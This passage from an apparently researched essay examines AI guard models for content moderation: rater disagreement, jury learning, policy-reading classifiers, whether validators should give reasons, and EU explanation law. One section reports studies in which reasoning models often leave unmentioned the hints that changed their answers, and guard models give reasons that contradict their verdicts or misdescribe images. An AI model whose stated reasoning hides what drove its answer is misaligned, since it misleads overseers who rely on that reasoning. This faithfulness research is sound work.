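| What the model learned from | Accuracy on these posts | Average confidence when wrong |
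|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 59.5% | 71.0% |
| Proportions of votes | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Each rater's labels, with predictions averaged | 55.3% | 49.5% |

The one-point gain from using proportions was not statistically significant. Both alternatives made the model less confident in its errors without making it more accurate.

Lower confidence helps a developer find doubtful cases only if the model is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Averaging 106 predictions tends to lower confidence wherever the predicted raters differ, including on posts where the average gives the right label. A model that reports shares of opinion should be tested on whether about 40% of people object when it predicts 40%, rather than on accuracy. Three raters per post are too few for that test. The *PLURIHARMS* data of Li and colleagues would allow a much better one because it has 100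 ratings for each request, though it covers only 150 requests.

Language models can't yet reliably replace raters whom a developer hasn't recruited. In the study by Saakyan and colleagues, models imitating other cultures did consistently better than labeling everything unsafe only on the two datasets that lacked some of the cultural quadrants, and using a larger model gave no clear improvement. A developer who used models in place of missing raters could report a disagreement that doesn't exist among real people.

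### A category between safe and unsafe

Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models in the earlier calibration tests, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a developer can run the model in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

The better mode depends on whose labels the developer uses to test it, because people who label datasets evidently draw the line in different places. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8B version in both modes. On OpenAI's moderation set, it had an F1 of 80.8 in loose mode and 68.2 in strict mode. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of chatbot replies, strict mode did better, with 69.9 against 64.3. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), loose mode did better in every language listed, with an average of 87.1 against 78.9. The model's three-way answers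 are the same in both modes, so these differences come entirely from how each mode counts the middle category.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* averages the scores from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. This is a reasonable way to show how well the model can match different standards. But a bank can tell which mode is better only if it already has labels that reflect its own standard. Without them, it should expect a lower score than the published average.

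Wang and colleagues themselves use five levels: "safe core", "safe leaning disputed", "boundary uncertain", "unsafe leaning disputed" and "unsafe core". To label users' requests and chatbots' replies, they ran three guard models. Qwen3Guard can give three answers and the other two can each give two, so there are 12 possible combinations (3 × 2 × 2). Unanimous answers went into the two core levels and the rest into the three between. The researchers used existing datasets to check that texts at higher levels were more often unsafe. They then trained a new guard model to give each level a probability, and turned the probabilities into a score from 0 to 100:

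score = 100 × (average level − 1) / 4

"Average level" here means the sum of the levels, numbered 1 to 5, each multiplied by its probability.

Five people then assigned levels to 600 items. The new model's level matched their most common answer 59.8% of the time and was within one level of it 91.7% of the time. The three guard models' original labels, which the new model was trained on, matched people less often, at 52.5%. People also compared 600 pairs of items. When the scores differed by at least 50 points, people agreed with the model's risk ranking in 96.6% of pairs. When the scores differed by less than 5, they agreed in 34.4%, called it a tie in about 38% and chose the opposite order in about 28%, so a moderator who sees scores of 52 and 55 shouldn't treat the second text as worse.

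This scale measures disagreement between guard models, which may differ because one of them is worse at interpreting the text. It also combines disagreement and severity in a single scale. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to "safe core" and "unsafe core" for the question about men. The average level is 3 and the score is 50, the same as if it had assigned all the probability to "boundary uncertain". A developer can see the difference only by keeping all five probabilities as well as the score.

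### Sending the text to a person

A validator can also abstain, returning no verdict and referring the text to a reviewer. The calculation for setting thresholds extends to this option. Suppose again that the bank loses 4 units by sending a rude reply and 1 by withholding a polite one, and that it loses 0.4 by having a reply reviewed. If a reply has probability p of being rude, the average loss is 4p from sending it and 1 − p from withholding it. Review gives the smallest loss when 0.4 is less than both, so when p is between 0.1 and 0.6. If the loss from review is more than 0.8, review is never the best choice. For a live chatbot, that loss includes the effect of making a customer wait.

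This calculation assumes that the reviewer always gets the answer right.

That may be nearly true when the uncertainty is about the text, because the reviewer can open the conversation and look for a table of ratings. It isn't true when people disagree. If 40% of people would call the question about men biased, a reviewer chosen at random has a 40% chance of failing it, so the outcome depends on who is working that day. The bank can avoid this by giving reviewers a policy that covers such questions, or by referring the questions to someone with the authority to decide, whose rulings it could then apply to similar questions.

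Muhumuza and colleagues recommend flagging disputed posts for human review, but they didn't test whether it works. One problem is the number of posts people would have to review. Raters disagreed about nearly half the posts in the study's training data, so a check that flagged every disputed post would send nearly half of them to reviewers. The share would probably be much smaller for a bank's replies, which are easier to judge than posts collected for hate-speech research.

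The other problem is finding the disputed texts. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to separate 485 texts that only one cultural quadrant would consider unsafe from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. The models had F1 scores of 72 and 71. A rule that flags everything would score about 67 because half the texts are disputed, and the weaker model was not significantly better than that rule. Suppose a model catches 72% of disputed texts and wrongly flags 28% of safe ones, and one text in ten is disputed. Only about 22% of the texts it flags would be disputed, roughly twice the rate in a random sample. It would also miss more than a quarter of the disputed texts, which is a lot for a system that decides what a chatbot may send without review.

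Training on clear cases didn't solve this. A model that had learned to separate texts everyone considered unsafe from safe ones couldn't also recognise disputed texts, although a model trained to separate disputed texts from safe ones could recognise those that everyone considered unsafe.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

If 40% of raters object to the question about men, the bank may want to know who they are. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (*Jury Learning*, 2022) designed a classifier whose operator chooses whose judgment it predicts. They trained it on comments and ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected, and it learned to predict each rater's answer from the text, the rater's background and the rater's other answers.

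The operator chooses the makeup of an imaginary twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men, or a certain number of conservatives. The software draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the text, and combines the predictions. It repeats this for 100 juries with the same makeup and returns the median jury's decision. The operator can also ask for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the decision.

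In Gordon and colleagues' sample output, the verdict is "toxic", 8 of 12 jurors vote for it, and 85% of the sampled juries reach it. Readers can easily mistake the 85% for the share of people who object. Suppose 60% of eligible raters would call a comment toxic. About 67% of twelve-person juries would then have a majority for "toxic", compared with about 98% of 120-person juries. The percentage rises with jury size even though nobody's opinion changes, so an operator who wants to know how divided people are should look at the jurors' votes.

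On the scale from 0 to 4, the individual predictions were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everybody. A version that used the raters' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating raters as individuals. For Black raters, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed the juries of 16. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times their share among the dataset's raters. On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's verdicts. Reversals were somewhat more common on divisive comments. Two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest. Some of the reversals may not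 be due to the choice of jurors, because the jury system also used a different and more accurate model. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the original raters, using the same model for both, would isolate the effect of the moderators' choices.

No real juror reads the text or discusses it with the others. An operator can also keep changing the seats until the jury gives the desired verdict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a biased operator can build a biased jury, and recommend publishing its composition. They also warn that a platform could use the jury to escape blame for its decisions. But if the bank publishes its jury, a customer can object to whoever chose the seats that it included no women, or too few. Using majority labels involves a similar choice about whose judgment counts, but usually no one has to defend it.

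### Raters who would accept either answer

A single rater may also find more than one label reasonable. Ana might think the question about men is biased on one reading and harmless on another. If the form offers only "biased" and "not biased", she has to pick one, and nobody will know that she would have accepted the other.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how forcing raters to choose one answer can hide the fact that they consider several reasonable. The paper attributes this indeterminacy to missing context and to incomplete definitions of words like "toxic". Raters can instead select every answer they consider reasonable, and the paper calls these selections a response set.

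| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "biased" | 40% | 10% |
| Accept only "not biased" | 60% | 30% |
| Accept either | 0% | 60% |
| Choose "biased" if they must pick one | 40% | 40% |
| Consider "biased" a reasonable answer | 40% | 70% |

In group B, half of the people who accept either answer choose "biased" when they have to pick, which makes the two groups' forced choices identical. If the bank's rule is to withhold anything that most raters could reasonably call biased, the bank should send the question in group A and withhold it in group B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which answers each rater finds reasonable unless the form has an option for every combination of answers. Collecting more forced choices doesn't help, but adding a "Maybe" option does, if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

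The same loss of information affects how developers choose a language model to judge text. They usually pick the model whose answers agree best with people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tested this practice on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. They asked each model for both kinds of answer, ten times per item. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. On a fluency task, for example, the estimated chance that a model that chose "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

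In the final version of their study, which covers nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues report that a judge chosen by forced-choice agreement can perform as much as 31% worse than one chosen with response sets. They measured performance on practical tasks, such as deciding which texts to suppress. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small ranked second to last on the toxicity task when they compared it with forced choices and first when they compared it with response sets.

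The 31% figure is a worst case from a simulation. The datasets recorded only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted the other answer, and they based their range of assumptions on the models' behaviour. Real raters may be less flexible than assumed, in which case the usual method would do less harm. The proof that forced choices lose information doesn't depend on the simulation.

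Collecting response sets takes more effort because each answer requires more thought, but a developer doesn't need them for every item. In the simulation, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to recover most of the benefit. A developer still can't tell from a "Maybe" why a rater is torn. Ana might choose it because she hasn't seen the table of ratings, because the form doesn't define "biased", or because she can't decide whether the generalisation is unfair. A follow-up question could distinguish these reasons.

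### The program still has to send the text or not

The program must still either show the question about men or withhold it, and every one of these designs can end in a decision. Jury learning returns a verdict next to the votes. Qwen3Guard's two modes turn three categories into two, and Wang and colleagues counted "boundary uncertain" as unsafe when they tested their guard model. Software needs a rule for acting on a judgment, but the developer can store that rule separately from the judgment itself.

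| Part of the record | Possible entry for the question about men |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 40% of raters would call it biased (30% to 50%) |
| Whose opinion | A sample of the bank's customers |
| Missing information | Classifier did not receive the earlier messages |
| Rule | Withhold if the estimate is above 50% |
| Who set the rule | Customer communications department |
| Action | Sent, and saved for review |

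With a record like this, the bank could change its rule to 30% and work out which past replies the new rule would have withheld, without judging them again. A homework site for children could apply a cutoff of 20% to the same estimate and withhold the question. Someone who complains could dispute the estimate, perhaps because the sample included few women, or accept it and argue that the rule is wrong. If the record contained only "fail", they would have to guess whether to dispute the estimate or the rule.

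The bank could also match its response to the kind of uncertainty. It could request the earlier messages when the text is unclear, send the reply and log it when opinion is divided, or pass a recurring moral question to the department that sets the policy. The software can't choose between these responses if it receives only a pass or a fail.

The extra information is worth collecting only if somebody uses it, and there is little evidence about what people do when they see disagreement. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw arguments for competing answers. The arguments seemed to come from an AI system, but the researchers had arranged them. People reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves when they saw these arguments than when they saw only how opinion was distributed. However, more reviewing takes time and doesn't necessarily produce better decisions.

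The bank could run its own test by giving half its reviewers only the verdict and the other half the full record. When the doubt is about the text, it could count each group's errors by checking their decisions against the complete conversation. When people disagree about what is fair, there is no agreed answer to check against, but the bank could still compare how consistently each group applies the policy and how often its decisions are overturned on appeal.

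## Should a validator give reasons?

Guardrails AI's page for Politeness Check gives "Are you insane? I'm not going to answer that!" as an example of text that fails. The error message is "The LLM says 'No'. The validation failed." It omits the question the model was answering. A developer can guess that the question was something like "Is this polite?", but can't tell whether the problem was the word "insane", the refusal or both, so doesn't know what to change.

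An error about a stray comma needs little explanation, because a developer who knows where the comma is can look up the rule. A full reason for a failed politeness check would have four parts.

| Part of the reason | Possible entry for the failed reply | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | "Replies must not insult the customer." | Read the bank's policy |
| The words | "Are you insane?" | Look at the reply |
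| Why the words break the rule | "They treat an ordinary question as a sign of madness." | Think about it, and perhaps argue |
| What would change the verdict | "'I can't answer that' would pass." | Run the check on the new sentence |

The value judgment is in the explanation of why the words break the rule. A format check can leave out that explanation because nobody disputes whether a comma is present.

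*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that most guard models return only a safety label. The paper's own model, ARBITER, also returns the phrases behind its verdict. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a later model whose JSON output includes the words that make a prompt unsafe.

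A validator can reveal its mistakes just by listing the words that triggered a failure. Hartmann and colleagues recount that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests of Perspective. If the software had reported "gay" as the trigger, anyone reading the result could have seen what was wrong.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

People accept many factual verdicts, such as a thermometer reading, without being given reasons. Moral verdicts seem different, and philosophers disagree about why.

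In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is right. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes him. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it or work out what follows for a similar case, such as wearing leather. Hills thinks this understanding matters for acting well, which gives people a strong reason not to simply defer to others on moral questions.

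A bank employee who edits a reply because it failed the check is in much the same position as Eleanor. The edited reply may be more polite, but the employee won't be any better at writing the next one.

Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) concerns people who accept a moral view solely on the word of someone who knows no more about the ordinary facts than they do. This seems odd, while relying on a weather forecaster does not. One explanation McGrath considers is that anyone can compare a forecaster's record with the weather, but there is no independent and reasonably uncontroversial way to check a moral adviser's record. A validator's record is hard to check for the same reason. A politeness check may agree with raters 95% of the time, but the raters may be wrong about what is polite.

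Other philosophers think deference is often fine. Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people regularly ask friends for moral advice, especially when they suspect their own interests are distorting their judgment, and that nothing is wrong with this. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), imagines someone who keeps supporting wars and later concluding that they were unjustified, while a friend judges each war correctly from the start. If this person refuses to defer to the friend about the next war, they take a greater risk of supporting an injustice just to make up their own mind.

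I find Enoch's argument persuasive, and it applies to some uses of validators. An employee at the end of a shift of angry calls may well be a worse judge of rudeness than a classifier trained on thousands of readers' opinions. But the person in Enoch's example has good evidence that the friend is reliable. A developer who sees only passes and fails can't get that evidence without judging every text independently. Reasons make reliability easier to assess, because a bad reason ("the reply mentions a religion") can reveal an unreliable check even when its verdict is right.

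A developer could trust a message such as "most of our raters would call this rude" as they would any other survey result, so the worry about deference doesn't apply to it.

Kate Vredenburgh defends a demand for reasons on different grounds in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests in institutions that have power over them and are hard to leave. She calls this informed self-advocacy. It requires knowing which rules an institution applies, what is supposed to justify them and how they led to a particular outcome. With that knowledge, a person can change what they do, point out a mistake or object to the rule itself.

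Vredenburgh's argument doesn't depend on any view about moral knowledge, so it covers factual errors as well as moral ones. It is stronger when the people being checked can't easily leave. Someone who dislikes a hobby forum's unexplained removals can go elsewhere, but an employee whose emails fail a politeness check can't change employers as easily.

### Guard models that read a policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a text, and returns a conclusion along with the reasoning that preceded it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which never receives the policy and has to infer what counts as a violation from thousands of examples that people labelled using the policy. Changing the policy therefore means retraining the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer edits the policy and runs the model again. OpenAI's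 examples include a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews.

OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' verdicts. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares both tools with general-purpose models. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it classified the text correctly under every policy.

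| Model | Correct under every policy (%) | F1 on OpenAI's moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B, without the extra training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

A score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, the score would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each (0.86⁵ is about 0.47). Even so, a developer who gives the model a long list of policies should expect at least one mistake on many texts.

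OpenAI names two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. It can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples, and it takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the texts that need closer examination. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing power.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a successor. In March 2026, its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced a set of ready-made policies for the same model. Other developers have built newer models of this kind. The model in *AdaGuard* (2026) reads a numbered list of rules and a record of what an AI agent did, writes an analysis, and lists the rules the agent broke. A version with 4 billion parameters gave the right overall verdict on 89.3% of cases in one test set and 71.8% in another.

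ROOST, an organisation that worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, claims in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that the model can explain its verdicts because it is a reasoning model. OpenAI is more careful, warning in its technical report that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the developer supplied. None of the accuracy figures measures how often this happens.

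### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

A reason can fit a verdict and still be false. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a separate classifier trained to guess a guard model's verdict from the model's stated reason, after the words that gave the verdict away were masked. The classifier guessed correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the test measured whether the reason matched the model's own verdict, so a coherent reason for a wrong verdict counted as a success.

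A validator's reasons can contradict its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models that identify a harm in their reasoning and then return "safe", and models that return "unsafe" after reasoning that supports allowing the text. A developer can catch these contradictions by reading the output, but only if it includes the reasons.

Reasons may also misdescribe the material. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, split guard models' explanations of images with text into single factual claims and had another model check each claim against the image. When a 7-billion-parameter model explained its verdicts step by step, between 19% and 27% of its claims about the images were unsupported, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, a method that let the model inspect parts of the image raised the accuracy of its verdicts from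 66.4% to 78.9%, but the share of supported claims fell slightly, from 73.3% to 71.4%.

Even a true and relevant reason may have played no part in the verdict. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they often add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a user's suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended that study to 12 models with public weights, whose rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

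A keyword search of the same outputs found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A product that hides the reasoning and shows users only a short final explanation could leave out a factor that influenced the answer. The rates depend on how researchers identify acknowledgments, and in Young's work different methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

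*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), however, reports that models trained to reason are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influenced them. According to the review of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, but models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

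Much moderation may be easy enough that a guard model doesn't need to reason. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small model once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had a reasoning guard model write its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. Na concludes that the reasoning largely justifies a verdict the model has already reached.

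The 5.08% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that relies on its reasoning can still reach the same verdict each time, just as a person who adds up a restaurant bill twice will usually get the same total. A better test would be to insert reasoning for the opposite verdict and see whether the model follows it. Na's other evidence is stronger. A simple measurement of the model's internal activity indicated "harmful" with a confidence of about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. However, the models tested had one to three billion parameters, and larger ones may make more use of their reasoning.

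Reasoning can change verdicts. A second paper called *AdaGuard* (2026), about an unrelated model, describes training that discourages reasoning on easy examples. At nearly every stage of training, reasoning corrected more of the model's verdicts than it made wrong.

When a guard model cites a rule, a developer can test whether the rule mattered by deleting it from the policy. Suppose a forum has ten rules, and a post breaks only the one against medical advice. Without that rule, the post should pass. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports results from this test. The verdict became "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned on, and only 36% for DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to apply written policies.

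A model that calls almost everything safe would also do well on this test, and Qwen3-4B without reasoning had an F1 score of only 26.9 under the full policy. It is fairer to compare DynaGuard with Qwen3-4B with reasoning, because their F1 scores were close, at 56.6 and 55.1. DynaGuard seems to have often failed texts for being generally objectionable, regardless of the policy. Changing the order of the rules also lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. If DynaGuard cited the medical-advice rule but still failed the post after the developer deleted that rule, the citation would not explain the verdict.

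Some training methods may encourage reasons of this sort. *ConsisGuard* and *LPG* both use example reasons that another model wrote after receiving the correct verdict. A guard model trained on these examples learns what a good justification looks like, which isn't the same as learning to reach a verdict by reasoning.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what a model will do when the input changes. In one example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a program's random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. Replacing them with "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30, as the explanation predicted. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict the effect of such edits.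 For now, a developer who wants to know what would change a verdict should make the change and rerun the check.

The bank could do this with "Are you insane?" If the stated reason for failing it is the insult, changing the question to "Are you sure?" should produce a pass. The bank should also change details that aren't part of the stated reason, such as the customer's name or dialect. If a different name reverses the verdict, something other than the insult affected it.

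### How people respond to explanations

Some of the best evidence on how explanations affect people comes from Reddit. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. Moderators chose when to explain, so they may have favoured users who already seemed willing to learn, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that.

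In a companion survey of 907 users whose posts moderators had recently removed, 37% didn't understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to expect to post again. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024) later studied two large Reddit communities and found that people who saw explanations of other users' removals went on to post more than similar people who hadn't.

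None of this research tested whether the explanations were faithful, and people may be satisfied with explanations that tell them very little. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was the empty "because I have to make copies". With twenty pages, the empty reason was no more effective than giving no reason. If a bank judged its explanations only by how fair customers found them, it could end up giving plausible explanations that have no connection to its verdicts.

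### What European law requires

European Union law requires explanations in some of these situations. The duties depend mainly on whose text it is and how the decision affects someone.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act has applied to all hosting services since February 2024. A forum that removes, hides or demotes a user's post because it is illegal or breaks the forum's terms must normally send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to include the facts the forum relied on, the legal ground or the term in question, why the post falls under it, whether the forum used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. A notice that said only "The LLM says 'No'" would fall well short. But a moderator could satisfy most of Article 17 without knowing why a classifier flagged the post, because the forum has to justify the removal under its terms rather than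 explain what happened inside the model.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating employees but not content moderation. The Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 depends on that definition, so the proposal could also delay the right to an explanation.

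The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned a woman down, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

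The ruling concerned credit, but it might apply to validators, whose makers also supply scores and leave the decisions to others. If a delivery company dropped couriers largely because a vendor's classifier had scored their messages as abusive, the vendor might be making automated decisions in the court's sense.

In February 2025, the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough, though an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. The ruling comes closer than Article 17 to requiring a faithful reason, since a plausible justification written afterwards wouldn't describe the procedure the company actually applied.

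| Use of an ethical check | Duty to explain |
|---|---|
| A forum removes an EU user's post | Yes, under Article 17 |
| A bank rates its employees' emails and uses the ratings to decide on dismissals | Probably under Article 86 once it applies, and under the GDPR if the decision is fully automated |
| A bank withholds its own chatbot's draft | Normally none |
| A developer filters toxic text out of training data | None to the writers under these provisions |

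The bank's politeness check normally falls outside all of these rules. The customer didn't write the withheld draft, screening a chatbot's replies for politeness isn't on the high-risk list, and a missing reply rarely has an effect comparable to losing a loan. These rules therefore don't prevent the bank from sending its developers the message "The LLM says 'No'" and giving its customers no explanation.

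### Easy cases and hard cases

Explaining every verdict would be expensive. Na puts the cost of a reasoning guard model at about a hundred times that of a small classifier. Most texts also don't need an explanation. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues for explaining mainly the hard cases, where the facts are complicated, the rule is vague or people's values conflict.

In an easy case, such as obvious spam, people want a correct decision quickly. In a hard case, they disagree about which decision would be correct, so accuracy can't show that a decision was good. The article therefore judges decisions in hard cases by the quality of the justification and by whether the people affected could take part. It compares hard cases to appeals in court. Of 43 free-speech cases the US Supreme Court decided over twenty years, 26 had dissenting opinions and 7 were decided five to four.

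The article proposes using language models to separate hard cases from easy ones, which is the weakest part of its plan. In a study by Saakyan and colleagues, models trained to find texts on which cultures disagree missed more than a quarter of them. A model can mistake a post that quotes a threat in order to report it for an easy case of a threat. The writer would then get a fast verdict without the explanation that would have exposed the mistake.

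A forum can reduce this risk by always naming the rule and the words that triggered it, which takes little effort, and by giving a full justification whenever someone objects. An objection is some evidence that the case wasn't easy, but people also object when they lose easy cases, and many people who have been wronged never complain.

Na similarly suggests pairing a fast classifier with a different model that writes an explanation only on request. Because the explanation comes from a different model, it can't be a record of how the classifier reached its verdict. It can still be useful as a justification if a person with authority over the policy, who is free to reverse the verdict, reads the explanation and agrees with it. Judges' written opinions are similar. Nobody can verify that an opinion describes the judge's actual reasoning, but it commits the court to a principle that the next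 person can cite. If the forum tells one user that it allows threats quoted in order to report them, another user can hold the forum to that rule.

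## When a fixed pass/fail rule is the right choice

The bank could keep its chatbot polite by giving software a list of things a reply must not contain, or by telling reviewers that replies should be respectful and letting them judge each one. Lawyers would call the list a rule and "be respectful" a standard, just as a speed limit is a rule and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Critics of ethical checks often object to the use of a rule where they think a standard belongs.

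In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule usually takes more work to write, because somebody has to work out its content in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone who tries to follow it, and every judge who applies it, has to work out what it requires. People are also more likely to do what a rule requires if they can easily find that out beforehand.

Suppose the bank could spend £10,000 on a detailed policy that software applies for a penny a reply, or £500 on a one-line standard that reviewers apply for £1 a reply. Leaving aside the cost of mistakes, the policy becomes cheaper after about 9,600 replies (9,500 / 0.99), which a large bank's chatbot might write in a morning.

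Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as separate from whether someone settles its content before or after people act. A rule can therefore run to fifty pages of exceptions, and a reviewer with ten seconds per reply may apply a standard very crudely. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontline reviewers and models make the vast majority of decisions on large platforms, and that platforms mostly don't let the reviewers use discretion. Policy teams write "black and white codes" for them, with instructions on when to pass a case to someone else. The realistic alternative to an automated check is therefore often a person with a checklist, which weakens any argument that compares the check with a thoughtful judge.

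### No vehicles in the park

A well-known argument about the limits of rules uses the example of a sign that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a pair of roller skates may not be. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart calls this uncertainty "open texture" and argues that better drafting can reduce it but never remove it. Legislators can't foresee every case, and until a case comes up, they don't fully know what they want. A council that bans cars has decided that quiet matters more than driving. It hasn't decided whether quiet matters more than a child's electric toy car, so a rule strict enough to settle that question would settle it "in advance, but also in the dark".

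Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts a reply by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who imagined a group of patriots wanting to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it's far from obvious that the sign should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply even the clear part of a rule without understanding its purpose. The bank's check faces the same problem when the chatbot quotes a threat at a customer's request.

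Hart was arguing against lawyers who thought rules hardly settle anything. According to Schauer, Hart believed they had spent too much time on difficult appeals and had forgotten the many easy cases that never reach a court. Some toxicity research is slanted toward hard cases in the same way, because researchers deliberately chose texts that divide people. Luu's *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* discusses an online game by David Turner in which players apply the rule against vehicles in the park to a small set of questions and can't agree on the answers. The game shows convincingly that borderline cases exist, but not how often they come up in a real park.

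### How consistent people and models are

A fixed check has advantages that don't depend on cost. The bank's developers can test a new chatbot against a published check before release, which they can't do with a supervisor's sense of tact. An auditor can rerun last year's replies through the same version of the check and see whether the verdicts match. A manager who wants an exception for one important client has to change the rule or override it openly.

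Models may also resist some kinds of pressure when judging an individual case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The study tested only one older model on one case, and ignoring sympathetic details is a merit only when they are irrelevant.

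Consistent treatment of similar texts is easier to measure. The social network Bluesky publishes its moderators' decisions, so researchers can compare them with those of other people and models. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts, many with images, under Bluesky's policy. Both studies used general-purpose models as guard models.

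| Who agreed with whom | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
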